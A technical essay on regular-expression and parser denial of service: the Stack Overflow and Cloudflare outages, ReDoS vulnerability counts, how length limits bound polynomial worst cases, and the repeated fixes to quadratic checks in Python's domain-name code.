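Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went down for 34 minutes on 20 July 2016. According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016), the site used a regular expression to remove white space from the start and end of each line. A simplified version is `\s+$`, which matches white space at the end of a line; `\s` stands for any white-space character.

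One user's post contained a line with about 20,000 white-space characters in a row, followed by something else. The matcher read all of them, failed to reach the end of the line, and started again from the second, then from the third, and so on. The number of checks therefore grew with the square of the number of white-space characters, to about 200 million in total. According to the post-mortem, this backtracking was not exponential but was still enough to cause the failure.

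The post was in the home page's list of questions, so the servers repeated the work each time someone opened that page. If a server makes a few hundred million such checks a second, this adds about a second to every visit. Stack Overflow's load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, used the same page to test whether they were working, and took them out of use when the page became too slow. In a passage quoted in Funky Penguin's *lazy monitoring breaks stuff*, the company says it believes that everything except the home page would have stayed available without this test. The company replaced the regular expression with ordinary string-handling code.

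### Cloudflare, 2019

Cloudflare runs servers that stand between websites and their visitors, and a firewall on these servers checks incoming requests against thousands of rules. At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, an engineer released a new rule to detect malicious scripts. Running the rule used all the processing capacity for web traffic on Cloudflare's servers worldwide, and visitors to its customers' websites got an error page. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, recalls hearing that traffic had fallen by 80%. The staff first suspected a new type of attack, but by 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall. They switched it off worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal at 14:09, 27 minutes after the release.

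The critical part of the rule was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which matches any text containing an equals sign. Graham-Cumming counted the matcher's steps on `x=` followed by more x's. It took 23 steps with one x after the sign, 33 with two, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. All four counts equal m² + 7m + 15, where m is the number of x's after the sign, so the growth is quadratic. The matcher takes so many steps because the first `.*` initially takes the whole text, and the matcher then has to back up to the equals sign. These texts all match the pattern, so a text can be slow to match even without a suffix that forces failure.

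The matcher took 4,067 steps to find that 20 x's with no equals sign did not match, more than seven times the 555 steps it took for a text two characters longer. Here it has to try every start position as well as every length for the first two loops. This gives 1,771 combinations, the number calculated above for three loops and 20 characters, and the growth is cubic.

If the matcher tries the shortest possibility first, it takes 11 steps instead of 555, because it reaches the equals sign almost immediately. This doesn't help when the match fails. When Graham-Cumming added a semicolon to the end of the pattern and the text didn't contain one, the matcher took 5,353 steps in either order.

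Several safeguards failed at Cloudflare. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use while trying to reduce the firewall's processor time. The tests checked which requests each rule matched but not how much processor time it used, and the new rule did not noticeably lengthen the test run. Cloudflare released most software in stages but sent firewall rules to all its servers within seconds to respond quickly to new threats. The engineers had planned to run the new rule without blocking any requests, but the matcher still had to check requests against it. Afterwards they restored the protection, inspected all 3,868 rules and planned to change to a matcher that guarantees linear time.

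One user's odd formatting caused the Stack Overflow outage and ordinary web traffic caused the Cloudflare outage, without an attacker in either case. Both patterns took polynomial time, so a developer who looked only for exponential patterns would have missed them.

### How common are reported flaws?

Bhuiyan and colleagues counted about 400 ReDoS records from 2014 to 2023 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which collects CVE records. These records covered software from six programming-language communities, including JavaScript, Python and Java. The researchers searched for records that mentioned regular expressions and kept those with terms such as "backtrack" or "denial of service". They then used names such as "npm" and "django" to assign each record to a community. They checked samples of the results and found no false matches.

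Mahassadi and colleagues give a newer and broader count of 490 ReDoS records, compared with 215,085 for other flaws, so ReDoS makes up about 0.2% of the total. The earliest record dates from 2010. They found fewer than 20 a year before 2020, 103 in 2020 and about 60 a year since. They connect the jump with malicious activity during the Covid pandemic, but a record shows only that someone reported a flaw, and better detection tools could also have increased the number of reports.

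The totals also depend on how researchers count. Wüstholz and colleagues reported more than 150 records in the same database in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than 20 a year since 2010. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (2026) counts flaws in the matchers rather than in the patterns programmers write for them. Of the 156 records it found from 2005 to 2025, 17% concerned ReDoS and 52% concerned memory errors.

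### Can anyone exploit them?

Many developers complain that ReDoS reports describe flaws that nobody can exploit. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected such comments from GitHub. A commenter on D3, a charting library, objected that programs almost never use it to process text from users. A commenter on npm, the JavaScript package manager, said that users would have to attack themselves. Maintainers have formally disputed several CVE records, and one critic calls ReDoS reports "malicious noise". Developers accept only about half of the automated fixes that GitHub's Dependabot tool proposes for ReDoS flaws, a lower share than for other security fixes.

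Popular scanners look only at the pattern and do not check whether an attacker's text can reach it. Wüstholz and colleagues checked both. They collected 2,864 regular expressions from 150 Java web applications and found 37 with exponential running time and 522 with lower but still superlinear running time, about 20% in all. They then traced where the text came from and what checks it had to pass. A slow pattern is harmless, for instance, if the program applies it only to the administrator's own email address. This analysis left 46 warnings, and for 41 of them the researchers built an attack that made the server hang for more than ten minutes. Only five of those 41 attacks involved patterns with exponential running time.

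These results support the complaint about scanners, since most of the slow patterns did not lead to a warning. But they also show that some ReDoS flaws are serious, including many that are not exponential. Severity scores in vulnerability databases are a poor guide to which flaws matter. Bhuiyan and colleagues attacked test servers with 100 texts a second, each 5,000 characters long. A flaw in the JavaScript library charset, rated 7.5 out of 10, had almost no effect on the average response time for other users. One in semver, rated 5.3, cut the number of requests the server could handle by more than 90%.

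Researchers do not agree on how slow a match must be to count as a vulnerability. In the studies that Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed, the thresholds range from 1 to 100 seconds, or from ten thousand to ten billion steps. They also knew of no public account of a real ReDoS attack. Attackers still seem to prefer floods of traffic, and Bhuiyan and colleagues leave open why.

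## How much does a length limit reduce the worst case?

The line that brought down Stack Overflow in 2016 contained about 20,000 white-space characters, and the matcher made about 200 million checks on it. If the site had broken every line after 1,000 characters, each line would have taken at most about 500,000 checks, or 1/400 of the original number. The post would have filled 20 such lines, for a total of at most about 10 million checks, or 1/20 of the original number.

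### The bound

The same calculation works for any polynomial growth rate. Suppose that a parser takes c × nᵏ steps on a unit of n characters, where c is a constant and k is the exponent that the doubling test measures. If the parser rejects every unit longer than L characters, no unit can take more than c × Lᵏ steps. A text of N characters has room for N/L units of the maximum length, which together take

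(N/L) × c × Lᵏ = c × N × Lᵏ⁻¹

steps. For a fixed L, this total is proportional to N. An attacker can't exceed it by mixing long and short units, because a unit of n characters takes c × nᵏ⁻¹ steps per character, and n is never more than L. Without the limit, the whole text could be a single unit and take c × Nᵏ steps. The limit therefore divides the worst case by (N/L)ᵏ⁻¹.

A quadratic parser with c = 1, running on a processor that performs 100 million steps a second, needs 10¹² steps, or about 2.8 hours, to parse a text of 1,000,000 characters as one unit. Splitting the text into units of 253 characters, the maximum length of a domain name, reduces the time to about 2.5 seconds. Except where a measurement is cited, the times below are calculated with the same c and processor speed, and real parsers will differ.

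The bound holds only if the parser checks every unit. A single unit of 100,000 characters that gets past the check takes 100 seconds to parse.

The parser must also be able to find the end of a unit quickly. Python's html.parser could not do this on a page of repeated `<a `, because the search for the end was the slow operation. The limit then has to apply to the search, which must stop after L characters. Even if the parser starts a new search at every character, it takes at most N × L steps, the bound for k = 2. On the string of 120,000 unfinished tags that took an hour, limiting each search to 1,000 characters would have reduced the number of character reads from 22 billion to at most 120 million.

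Finally, work involving several units at once must be linear. Apache's old method of joining repeated header fields was not linear. Suppose a server copies everything it has joined so far each time it adds a field. If 819,000 bytes arrive in 100 fields, it copies about 41 million bytes. If they arrive in 10-byte fields, it copies about 34 billion. A maximum field length does not help against this attack, because short fields cause the most copying. Nested `<div>` tags, each only five characters long, have the same effect on an HTML parser.

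### What common limits allow

The table gives the time for one unit of the maximum length.

| Limit in characters | Quadratic, k = 2 | Cubic, k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.00004 s | 0.0025 s | 0.16 s |
| 253 | 0.0006 s | 0.16 s | 41 s |
| 1,000 | 0.01 s | 10 s | 2.8 hours |
| 8,192 | 0.67 s | 1.5 hours | 1.4 years |

With a limit of 1,000 characters, a single quadratic operation finishes too quickly for a user to notice, but a parser whose running time grows with the fourth power of the input length can still run for hours. If a text of a million characters is parsed in units of 1,000, the worst case is a thousand times longer than for one unit. That is 10 seconds for quadratic growth, 2.8 hours for cubic growth and 116 days for fourth-power growth.

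The constant c also matters. Python's domain-name decoder took 70 seconds for 5,000 characters, so its c is about 280 and its times are about 280 times those in the quadratic column.

Some kinds of text have to be long. Wüstholz and colleagues found that for most of the flaws they discovered in Java web applications, users could have good reason to send very long input. They cite Amazon product reviews, which could have up to 5,000 words, or about 25,000 characters. A quadratic match on text that long takes about 6 seconds, and a cubic one takes about 43 hours.

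### Exponential growth

When the matching time doubles with each added character, a safe length limit is usually too short to be useful. The pattern `(aa*)*` takes about 11 seconds to reject 30 a's followed by a b. Under a limit of 63 characters, an attacker can send 62 a's followed by a b, which would take more than 1,400 years to reject.

Some exponential patterns need several characters for each doubling. *Static Analysis for Regular Expression Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2013) describes an attack string with a prefix of 3 characters and a core of 5. With 100 copies of the core, the string has 503 characters and takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps to process. A limit of 253 characters allows 50 copies, which take about 130 days. A limit of 63 allows only 12 copies, or about 4,000 steps, so it would stop this attack. But a developer relying on that limit would have to know that no shorter core exists.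 Wüstholz and colleagues conclude that limiting the length typically works only for patterns whose growth is less than exponential.

### Choosing a limit

A developer can also start from the longest acceptable delay and work backwards. Let B be the time budget for one unit in seconds and r the number of steps the processor performs each second. The unit must take no more than B × r steps, so c × Lᵏ ≤ B × r, and therefore

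L ≤ (B × r / c)^(1/k).

For exponential growth of c × 2ᴸ steps, the corresponding limit is log₂(B × r / c).

| Growth | Longest unit for 0.1 s | Longest unit for 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3,162 | 10,000 |
| Cubic | 215 | 464 |
| k = 4 | 56 | 100 |
| Exponential, 2ᴸ | 23 | 26 |

A mistake in the exponent is much worse than a mistake in the processor speed. If the processor is half as fast as the developer assumed, the delay doubles. If the developer allows 3,162 characters because the code looks quadratic when it is cubic, the delay is more than five minutes instead of a tenth of a second.

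Developers rarely know c and r separately, but they can calculate the limit from one timing. If a worst-case unit of n₀ characters takes T₀ seconds, the limit is n₀ × (B/T₀)^(1/k). For Python's decoder, the 5,000-character timing gives a limit of 189 characters for a budget of 0.1 seconds. The test unit has to be long enough for the exponent to have stabilized, and a service on slower machines needs a lower limit.

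The tool by Wüstholz and colleagues starts from a time limit and lengthens an attack string until Java's matcher exceeds it. It usually needs only a few runs because it predicts the necessary number of repetitions from the pattern's growth rate. It then compares the resulting length with any length check in the program. In one of their examples, a program matches email addresses against a superlinear pattern but first rejects any address over 254 characters. The shortest string that could exceed the time limit is longer than that, so the tool gives no warning.

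These formulas bound the delay from one unit. The whole text stays within the budget only if its length also satisfies N ≤ B × r / (c × Lᵏ⁻¹). With a quadratic parser, units of 253 characters and a budget of 0.1 seconds, the maximum length is about 39,500 characters.

### Per-unit, count and total limits

A per-unit limit caps the length of each unit, a count limit caps the number of units, and a total limit caps the length of the whole text. Apache has settings for all three. Tenable's *10.3 Ensure the LimitRequestFieldsize Directive is Set to 1024 or Less*, a configuration check from a security company, gives 8,190 bytes as the default maximum for one header field. According to an older O'Reilly handbook, the default maximum is 100 fields per request, and clients rarely send more than 20. In O'Reilly's *LimitRequestBody Directive*, the default for the request body (the part after the header)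 is 0, which means no limit.

| Limit | Apache setting | Default in these sources | What an attacker can do if it is the only limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-unit | LimitRequestFieldSize | 8,190 bytes | Send any number of units of the maximum length |
| Count | LimitRequestFields | 100 fields | Send one enormous unit |
| Total | LimitRequestBody | None | Use the whole allowance for one unit, or for many tiny ones |

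Together, the first two settings also limit the total size of the header fields to 819,000 bytes. If a program behind the server does quadratic work on each field, 100 fields of 8,190 bytes take 67 seconds. With Tenable's recommended maximum of 1,024 bytes, an eighth of that length, 100 fields take about 1 second, a sixty-fourth of the time.

A limit on the number of parts in an input can sometimes make a slow pattern safe without a limit on length. The cubic pattern for product addresses in the Wüstholz study is slow only on addresses with a long row of slashes. The example program first splits the address at its slashes and continues only if there are exactly five parts, so it never runs the pattern on an attack string.

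None of these limits restricts how often an attacker can send a request. If each request takes 0.1 seconds to process, ten requests a second keep one processor fully occupied. Wüstholz and colleagues make this objection to time limits on matching, and it applies equally to length limits. The service therefore also needs a rate limit, a maximum number of requests in a given period.

A length limit forces the attacker to send more text. To keep a processor busy, an attacker has to supply r / (c × Lᵏ⁻¹) characters a second. A rate of 100 characters a second is enough against a quadratic parser that accepts a million characters as one unit. With a limit of 8,192 characters per unit, the attacker needs about 12,000 a second, and with a limit of 253, about 400,000. At that rate the attack starts to resemble an ordinary flood, which volume-based defences are more likely to detect.

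### Text that grows after the check

Programs often change a text between the length check and the slow operation, and some changes, such as normalisation, can make it longer. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, sometimes has several ways to represent what readers would consider the same text, and normalisation converts them to a single form. Compatibility normalisation also replaces special forms with ordinary ones, such as a circled ⓔ with a plain e.

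The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* lists U+FDFA, a single character that represents an entire Arabic phrase, as the case with the largest possible growth. Compatibility normalisation expands it to 18 characters, so a text of 1,000 such characters passes a 1,000-character limit and then grows to 18,000. This multiplies quadratic running time by 18², or 324, raising it from 0.01 seconds to 3.2 seconds, and cubic running time by 18³, or 5,832, raising it from 10 seconds to 16 hours.

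The growth factor depends on whether the program counts bytes or characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web pages, the Arabic character takes 3 bytes and the written-out phrase takes 33, so the text grows only 11-fold. A limit of 1,000 bytes admits at most 333 of these characters, which become 5,994 characters after normalisation.

Changing a text to capitals can also lengthen it, as when German "Fluß" becomes "FLUSS". The Unicode Consortium gives a maximum factor of 3 for this change. It also warns that NFC, a common form of normalisation, can triple the length of a text, and that programmers wrongly assume it never lengthens text. These figures come from a security report that nobody has maintained since 2014, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*. The security report advises programmers to recalculate the factors for the version of Unicode they use.

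Normalisation can lengthen text, so it is usually better to check the length twice than to divide the limit by the growth factor, which would reduce a limit of 1,000 characters to 55 and reject a lot of ordinary text. The first check applies a generous limit to restrict the work of normalising. The second applies the strict limit after normalisation, just before the slow operation.

The first check is necessary because normalisation can be slow too. It puts combining marks, such as accents and dots that attach to a letter, into a standard order. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a digit followed by 10,000 umlauts and one dot that belongs below the digit. The dot has to move to the front, so the program must read all the marks before it can output any of them. The consortium is concerned about the memory this requires, but the sorting can also take a lot of time. A program that sorts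 by swapping neighbouring marks needs 25 million swaps for 5,000 umlauts followed by 5,000 such dots.

The consortium's Stream-Safe Text Format allows at most 30 such marks in a row. This limit applies to the text after compatibility normalisation, so the count already includes any growth. If a run is longer, the program inserts an invisible character that stops marks from moving past it, rather than rejecting the run. Sorting 30 marks takes at most 435 swaps, so 10,000 marks split into runs of 30 take at most about 145,000.

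### What the check costs

Many programming languages store the length of each string, so checking it against the limit takes a single comparison, however long the text is. In others, such as C, the program may have to count characters until it reaches an end marker, but it can stop once the count exceeds the limit L.

Text from a network arrives in pieces, and the program may not know the total length in advance. Under *RFC 9112*, the specification of the web protocol HTTP/1.1, a recipient reads the body of a message until it has received the stated number of bytes or until the connection closes. If the sender states a length above the limit, the server can refuse the body before reading it. Otherwise the server has to count the bytes as they arrive and stop when they exceed the limit.

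The specification requires recipients to parse messages as bytes, because treating them as Unicode characters can create security flaws. An early length check on a message therefore counts bytes. A UTF-8 character takes one to four bytes, so a limit of L bytes allows at most L characters, and only L/4 if every character takes four bytes.

To enforce a per-unit limit, the program keeps a running count and resets it at each separator, such as the dot between two domain labels. This takes a fixed amount of work per byte, so a million bytes take about a hundredth of a second. Code on Searchfox, a site for browsing Mozilla's source code, enforces the Stream-Safe limit this way. It stores only the number of marks since the last ordinary character and at most one character waiting for output.

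A length check can itself take quadratic time if the program adds each piece of input to a buffer and then recounts the whole buffer. The same mistake made html.parser slow on pages that arrived in pieces. Adding the length of each new piece to a running total avoids the problem.

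## What did repeated fixes to Python's domain-name code show?

Python programs can convert international domain names with a module in the standard library or with a separate package called idna. Both enforced the 63-byte limit on labels, but only after processing the text in quadratic time. Between 2022 and 2026, developers needed several attempts to add a length check in every necessary place.

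### How a domain name becomes ASCII

The domain name system, which translates names into network addresses, was built for ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and hyphens). To support other scripts, software encodes each non-ASCII label with a method called Punycode and adds the prefix `xn--`. For example, `pythön.org` becomes `xn--pythn-mua.org`, where `pythn` contains the original ASCII letters and `mua` encodes the missing `ö` and its position.

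The 63-byte limit applies to the encoded label, including the prefix. A whole name may take up 255 bytes in DNS messages, including a length byte before each label and a zero byte at the end. That leaves 253 characters for the name as people write it, or 254 with the optional final dot.

Davies (2026) points out in *Merge commit from fork* that every Unicode character adds at least one byte to the encoded form of a name. A program can therefore reject any name of more than 254 characters without encoding it. A shorter name may still be too long once encoded, so the program also has to measure the encoded labels.

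Some rules make the validity of one character depend on the rest of the label:

- A label that contains a right-to-left letter, such as a Hebrew one, may not contain any left-to-right letter. It must also begin and end with a right-to-left letter.
- The Japanese middle dot (・) is valid only if the label also contains a Japanese or Chinese character.
- Arabic digits may not share a label with the variants used in Persian and Urdu.
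- A zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from connecting, is valid only in certain positions between letters.

The simplest way to apply such a rule is to scan the label each time one of these characters occurs. If nearly every character in the label starts a scan, the work is quadratic in the label's length.

### The standard library, 2022

Until November 2022, the standard library checked the direction of writing like this:

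```
for each character in the label:
    if it is a right-to-left character:
        search the whole label for a left-to-right character
        check the first and last characters
```

On a label of n Hebrew letters, the search finds nothing, and the code runs it n times although once would be enough. This takes n² checks, which is 64,009 for a label of 253 characters and 10 billion for one of 100,000. Python Security gives a time of 70 seconds for 5,000 characters. If the time grows in proportion to the number of checks, the shorter label would take about 0.2 seconds and the longer one nearly 8 hours.

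A hostile server could send such a label in the Location header of a redirect. This matters for any program that follows redirects automatically, as many LLM agents do.

The 63-byte limit did not help because of its place in the code. To decode a label, Python converts the Punycode to Unicode and then encodes the result again, to confirm that this gives back the original label. The second conversion first runs a preparation step, which includes the direction check, and measures the label only at the very end:

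```
decode a label:
    convert the label from Punycode to Unicode
    prepare the result, including the direction check
    convert it back to Punycode
    reject it if it is over 63 bytes
```

The fix on Python's main development branch, *gh-98433*, moved the search out of the loop, so Python searches each label only once and 100,000 characters need 100,000 checks instead of 10 billion. It also added a line at the start of the decoder that rejects any label longer than 1,024 characters.

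The new limit is about 16 times the legal maximum because the preparation step can shorten a label. It deletes characters that have no meaning in a domain name, such as the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break across lines. A label with many of these characters can exceed 63 characters before preparation and be legal afterwards. According to a comment in the code, the standard sets no maximum before preparation, but having one "makes practical sense". The release note in Chromium's copy of Python states that the new limit could affect only labels consisting mostly of these characters.

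Without the change to the loop, the limit of 1,024 characters would have been weak protection, because the old decoder took 2.9 seconds for 1,000 characters. The limit does keep long labels from reaching any later step, fast or slow.

Only the main branch, which became Python 3.12, received both changes. Smith's patch for Python 3.11 and the patch for 3.7 contain the new loop, which is the more important change, but no early limit. The message for the openSUSE Linux version, *gh-98433* (Smith, 2022), mentions an early length check, but the code contains only the new loop.

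The tests also differ between versions. On the main branch, the test requires a label of about 1,100 characters to produce the message "way too long", which only the early check can produce. In 3.7 and 3.11, the message only has to contain "too long", which the old 63-byte check already produced. The old, slow decoder would have passed that test, because the new loop accepts and rejects exactly the same labels as the old one. A test for an early limit has to show when the rejection happens, either by checking for a distinct message or by measuring the time it takes.

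The early limit also covers only decoding. In a later copy of the module distributed by Debian, the function that encodes a label checks the length of ASCII text immediately, but it still prepares a non-ASCII label of any length and converts it to Punycode before checking the result against the limit. The direction check no longer makes this take quadratic time, but every other step before the length check must also be fast for long labels to be handled quickly.

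Vranken had reported the flaw privately on 9 September 2022. The developers fixed it in the main branch on 8 November and released corrected versions on 6 December, 88 days after the report.

### The idna package, 2024

The standard library follows the original rules for international domain names, published in 2003. The idna package, maintained by Kim Davies, follows the 2008 revision, which contains the rules for middle dots and Arabic digits. Because the package is separate code, the 2022 repair to the standard library had no effect on it.

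Vranken also found quadratic behaviour in `idna.encode()`. Version 3.7 of the package, released on 11 April 2024, was meant to remove it. GitHub's *GHSA-JJG7-2V4V-X38H* (2024) describes the fix only in general terms, stating that the function now rejects the harmful strings without the excessive work.

In *CVE-2024-3651 python-idna*, a discussion Benatto (2024) opened on Red Hat's bug tracker, Lumír Balhar tried to work out what had changed between versions 3.6 and 3.7. He encoded ten a's followed by a zero-width non-joiner. To check the non-joiner, version 3.6 looked back through all ten letters, while version 3.7 stopped after the first. The fix seems to have made this one search end as soon as the answer was clear.

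Balhar could not at first find an input that took noticeably longer in the old version. With 1,000 a's, the number of function calls fell from 14,231 to 9,337, but the measured time rose from 0.005 to 0.018 seconds, though times this short cannot be compared reliably. His text also contained only one non-joiner, so it caused only one long search, which takes linear time. A quadratic attack needs many characters that each start a long search. Three days later, he reported that a working example was available.

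Installing the repair took much longer than writing it. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, released updates for its main products from May 2024. The last update on the tracker, for an old release under extended support, came out on 23 October, more than six months after version 3.7.

### The incomplete fix, 2026

Version 3.7 had made one search faster, but the length check still came after the separate searches for the middle-dot and Arabic-digit rules. In the package code in Chromium's repository, the encoder checks every character of a non-ASCII label against the rules, converts the label to Punycode, and only then compares the encoded length with the 63-character limit.

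Stan Ulbrych reported the remaining flaw, which became CVE-2026-45409. GitHub's *GHSA-65PC-FJ4G-8RJX* (2026) calls it the same issue as in 2024 and gives two inputs that trigger it. One repeats an Arabic zero. For each zero, the code searches the whole label for a Persian or Urdu digit and finds none. The other repeats the middle dot and ends with one Chinese character, 漢, which makes every dot valid. To check each dot, the code has to read past all the others to reach that character. Without it, the first dot would be invalid and the function would stop after a single search.

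When n − 1 of a label's n characters are dots, each dot causes a search through all n characters, for a total of n(n − 1) character reads. That is about 64,000 reads for a label of 253 characters and about 10 billion for one of 100,000. At 100 million reads a second, the rate assumed earlier, the short label takes less than a thousandth of a second and the long one takes 100 seconds, though Python code is usually slower than that. An attacker gains nothing by putting several oversized labels in one name, because the first one to fail the late check ends the call.

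Davies released version 3.14 on 10 May 2026, 25 months and six intermediate versions after the first fix. It rejects names of more than 254 characters before it examines their labels. Version 3.15 followed two days later and added a similar check for each label:

```
encode a name:
    reject the name if it is over 254 characters         (new in 3.14)
    for each label:
        reject the label if it is over 254 characters    (new in 3.15)
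        for each character with a context rule:
            search the label
        convert the label to Punycode
        reject the label if it is over 63 bytes
```

Neither version changed the searches, so a label of 253 middle dots and Chinese characters still needs up to 64,000 reads, but the label of 100,000 characters now needs none.

The new tests use both kinds of input with 8,000 repetitions, which would have required about 64 million reads per call. They require the package to reject the text in less than a second. Unlike the test in the older Python versions, they would detect a change that put the length check after the slow work again.

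### Covering every entry point

The check in version 3.14 protected programs that called `encode()` or `decode()` with a whole name. But the package also has functions that convert or check a single label, and calling these directly bypassed the check. The package's incremental codec, which converts text arriving in pieces, also bypassed it because it used the per-label functions.

A contributor with the username metsw24-max wrote the patch for version 3.15 the day after 3.14 came out. It puts the check in `check_label()`, which the other label functions call:

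| Entry point | Up to 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `encode()` and `decode()` | No early limit | 254 per name | 254 per name |
| `alabel()`, `ulabel()` and `check_label()` | No early limit | No early limit | 254 per label |
| Incremental codec | No early limit | No early limit | 254 per label |

A check in a shared inner function is harder to bypass than one in each outer function, because any new outer function that calls the inner one is protected automatically. But the inner check only protects the work that comes after it, so the package needs the outer checks too.

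The patch sets the limit for a single label at 254, although no valid label is longer than 63 bytes. The package also supports UTS #46, a set of compatibility rules from the Unicode Consortium, and its lenient decoding accepts some labels over 63 characters, which a limit of 63 would have rejected. The looser limit allows 64,000 reads for one label, about 16 times as many as a limit of 63 would, but that is still too few to matter.

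OSV's *PYSEC-2026-215* (2026) lists 3.14 among the affected versions and 3.15 as the first safe one, although 3.14 closed the bypass according to its changelog.

Davies has since added further limits. According to idna's *History*, version 3.17, released on 28 May 2026, introduced a general maximum of 1,024 characters for the package's public functions. This appears to close a gap in version 3.14, which did not limit the text that went into the optional UTS #46 conversion. `encode()` performs this conversion before it applies the 254-character limit, because the conversion can change the text's length.

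Version 3.20 also made the incremental codec enforce the maximum length for the whole name. Until then, an application could pass it any number of acceptable labels. The limit on each label still prevented quadratic work, but the codec could accept names that `encode()` would reject. The commit log in Chromium's repository lists this change in a branch named after fuzzing findings, so an automated test probably exposed the gap. Davies had added fuzz tests for the incremental codec only that summer.

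### How serious were the flaws?

Organisations that track vulnerabilities usually rate them from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and on how badly an attack affects the service's availability.

Red Hat's *CVE-2022-45061* lists a severity score of 7.5 from three organisations, including Red Hat, for the flaw in the standard library's decoder. All three assumed a network attack with a high impact on availability. Red Hat still called the flaw moderate because an attack makes one program unresponsive but leaves the rest of the system running.

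The organisations disagreed more about the severity of the 2024 flaw in idna. OSV's *CVE-2024-3651* (2024) gives it a score of 6.2, assuming the attacker needs local access. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3651* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 7.5. Rapid7's *Gentoo Linux* (2024), from a security company, gives 8, assuming an attack over a network.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45409* gives the 2026 flaw a score of 5.3, while NVD's *CVE-2026-45409 Detail* shows a score of 6.9 from GitHub. The scores are not directly comparable because GitHub used a newer version of the scoring system. Both scores are based on an attack over the network with a low impact on availability. In 2024, GitHub assumed local access and a high impact for what it now describes as the same issue.

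These differences in score come mostly from different assumptions about the programs that use the package. A slow label delays only one user when a command-line tool converts names its own user types, but it can block everyone when a server converts names from strangers in its event loop. A single score for the library cannot describe both cases. The scores also don't measure how long an attack lasts, which depends on the longest name the program accepts.

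GitHub also classed both idna flaws under CWE-1333, the entry for slow regular expressions, although the searches that caused them are ordinary loops. A ReDoS scanner would not have found either flaw.

### Checking the length before the call

In both 2024 and 2026, GitHub advised callers who could not upgrade to reject names longer than 253 characters before calling `idna.encode()`. A program that followed this advice in April 2024 was already protected against the inputs published in May 2026, which are harmful only when long. The package itself added an equivalent check only after the second report. If version 3.7 had included that check, the rules for middle dots and digits would still have taken quadratic time, but nobody could have used them to stall `encode()`.

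A length check in the calling code works only if the programmer knows to add it. Many applications use idna only through another library. If that library accepts names from several sources, such as user input, redirects and configuration files, it needs to check the names from each one. Enforcing the limit inside idna is therefore safer.

The caller also has to apply the 253-character limit to the host name alone, since the path can make a complete web address much longer. A program that normalises the name has to measure it again before passing it on.

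## Do length limits hold up in experiments and on live services?

Outside domain-name code, most of the evidence on length limits comes from research on regular expressions. Researchers have built attack strings, timed them at different lengths and probed live websites.

### The case for limits

Many published attacks need far more text than a web server accepts in a header. Bhuiyan and colleagues report that the strings used in *The impact of regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) in practice* (Davis, Coghlan and colleagues, 2018) had to be 100,000 to 1,000,000 characters long to cause a 10-second delay. Two common web servers, nginx and Apache Tomcat, accept at most 8 KB of headers. If the delay grows quadratically, cutting a 100,000-character string to 8,192 characters reduces the delay from 10 seconds to 0.07 seconds, and cutting a 1,000,000-character string to that length reduces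 it to less than a thousandth of a second.

Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on ReDoS from leading conferences and list an input length for 13 of them. Nine of those assume more than 8 KB of text, and one goes up to 50 million characters. Another ranges from 1,500 to 9,000 characters, and the remaining three use only 128. But one of those three counts a pattern as vulnerable at 100,000 steps, which take about a thousandth of a second at the rate assumed earlier. The other two set the threshold at 100 million and 10 billion steps. A cubic pattern takes only about 2 million steps on 128 characters, so these two papers count only patterns with much steeper growth as vulnerable.

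The papers make other doubtful assumptions besides the one about length. All 35 assume that the attacker controls the input, but only 7 consider whether a whole application would let that input reach the slow pattern. The others examine a pattern alone or inside a library. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, 32 of the papers also assume that attackers can send large requests as often as they like, although many services restrict both size and frequency.

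This is a good argument against attacks that need one enormous header, but comments, uploaded documents and most data sent between programs travel in the request body. According to the sources cited earlier, Apache doesn't limit the size of the body by default. Ten seconds is also a high threshold. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that an attacker with modest resources could harm a test server with delays of less than a second.

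### A better string of the same length

The length an attacker needs also depends on how well the string suits the pattern. *PUFFERDOS* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular, unnamed library that colours program code for display. One of its functions uses a regular expression to check whether a text looks like XML, a markup format similar to HTML. The function applies an early limit by passing only the first 1,000 characters to the matcher.

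When the researchers ran the pattern on its own, the matcher took about 10 seconds to process a typical attack string of 500,000 characters. In the library, the length limit reduced this to 0.1 seconds. The researchers then built a different string of exactly 1,000 characters, and the program hung for more than 4,000 seconds (over an hour).

The limit cut the older string's length to 1/500 but its running time only to 1/100, whereas superlinear growth would have reduced the time by a larger factor than the length. Fixed costs may make up most of the remaining 0.1 seconds. The new string took 4,000 seconds, which is of the same order as the earlier calculation of 2.8 hours for 1,000 characters when running time grows with the fourth power of the length. A limit of 1,000 characters would have been low enough for a quadratic pattern. Anyone who tested this library only with the older string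 would have concluded that the limit worked.

Xu and colleagues build their attack strings by counting the places where each loop in a pattern can stop. A good string has as many combinations of these places as the permitted length allows. Repeating a short piece of text gives more stopping places than repeating a long one. Choosing characters that several loops accept also helps, because it raises the exponent.

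The order of the characters also affects how much work matching takes. When the made-up pattern `.*a.*b.*c` is run on a text without a c, the first loop can stop before any a and the second before any later b. There are more combinations to try when all the a's come first, because every a can then combine with every b. In alternating text such as `ababab`, the a's near the end have few b's after them.

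| Letters in the text | Combinations if they alternate | Combinations if the a's come first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a's and 3 b's | 6 | 9 |
| 500 a's and 500 b's | 125,250 | 250,000 |

Grouping the letters roughly doubles the work when there are two kinds, and multiplies it by nearly 24 when there are four kinds with enough repetitions of each.

Xu and colleagues present these rules as proven, but the proofs rely on the heuristic that more stopping places always mean more work. That heuristic assumes each loop can match a long stretch of text. When a pattern limits a loop to 20 repetitions, for instance, their strings sometimes do worse than older ones.

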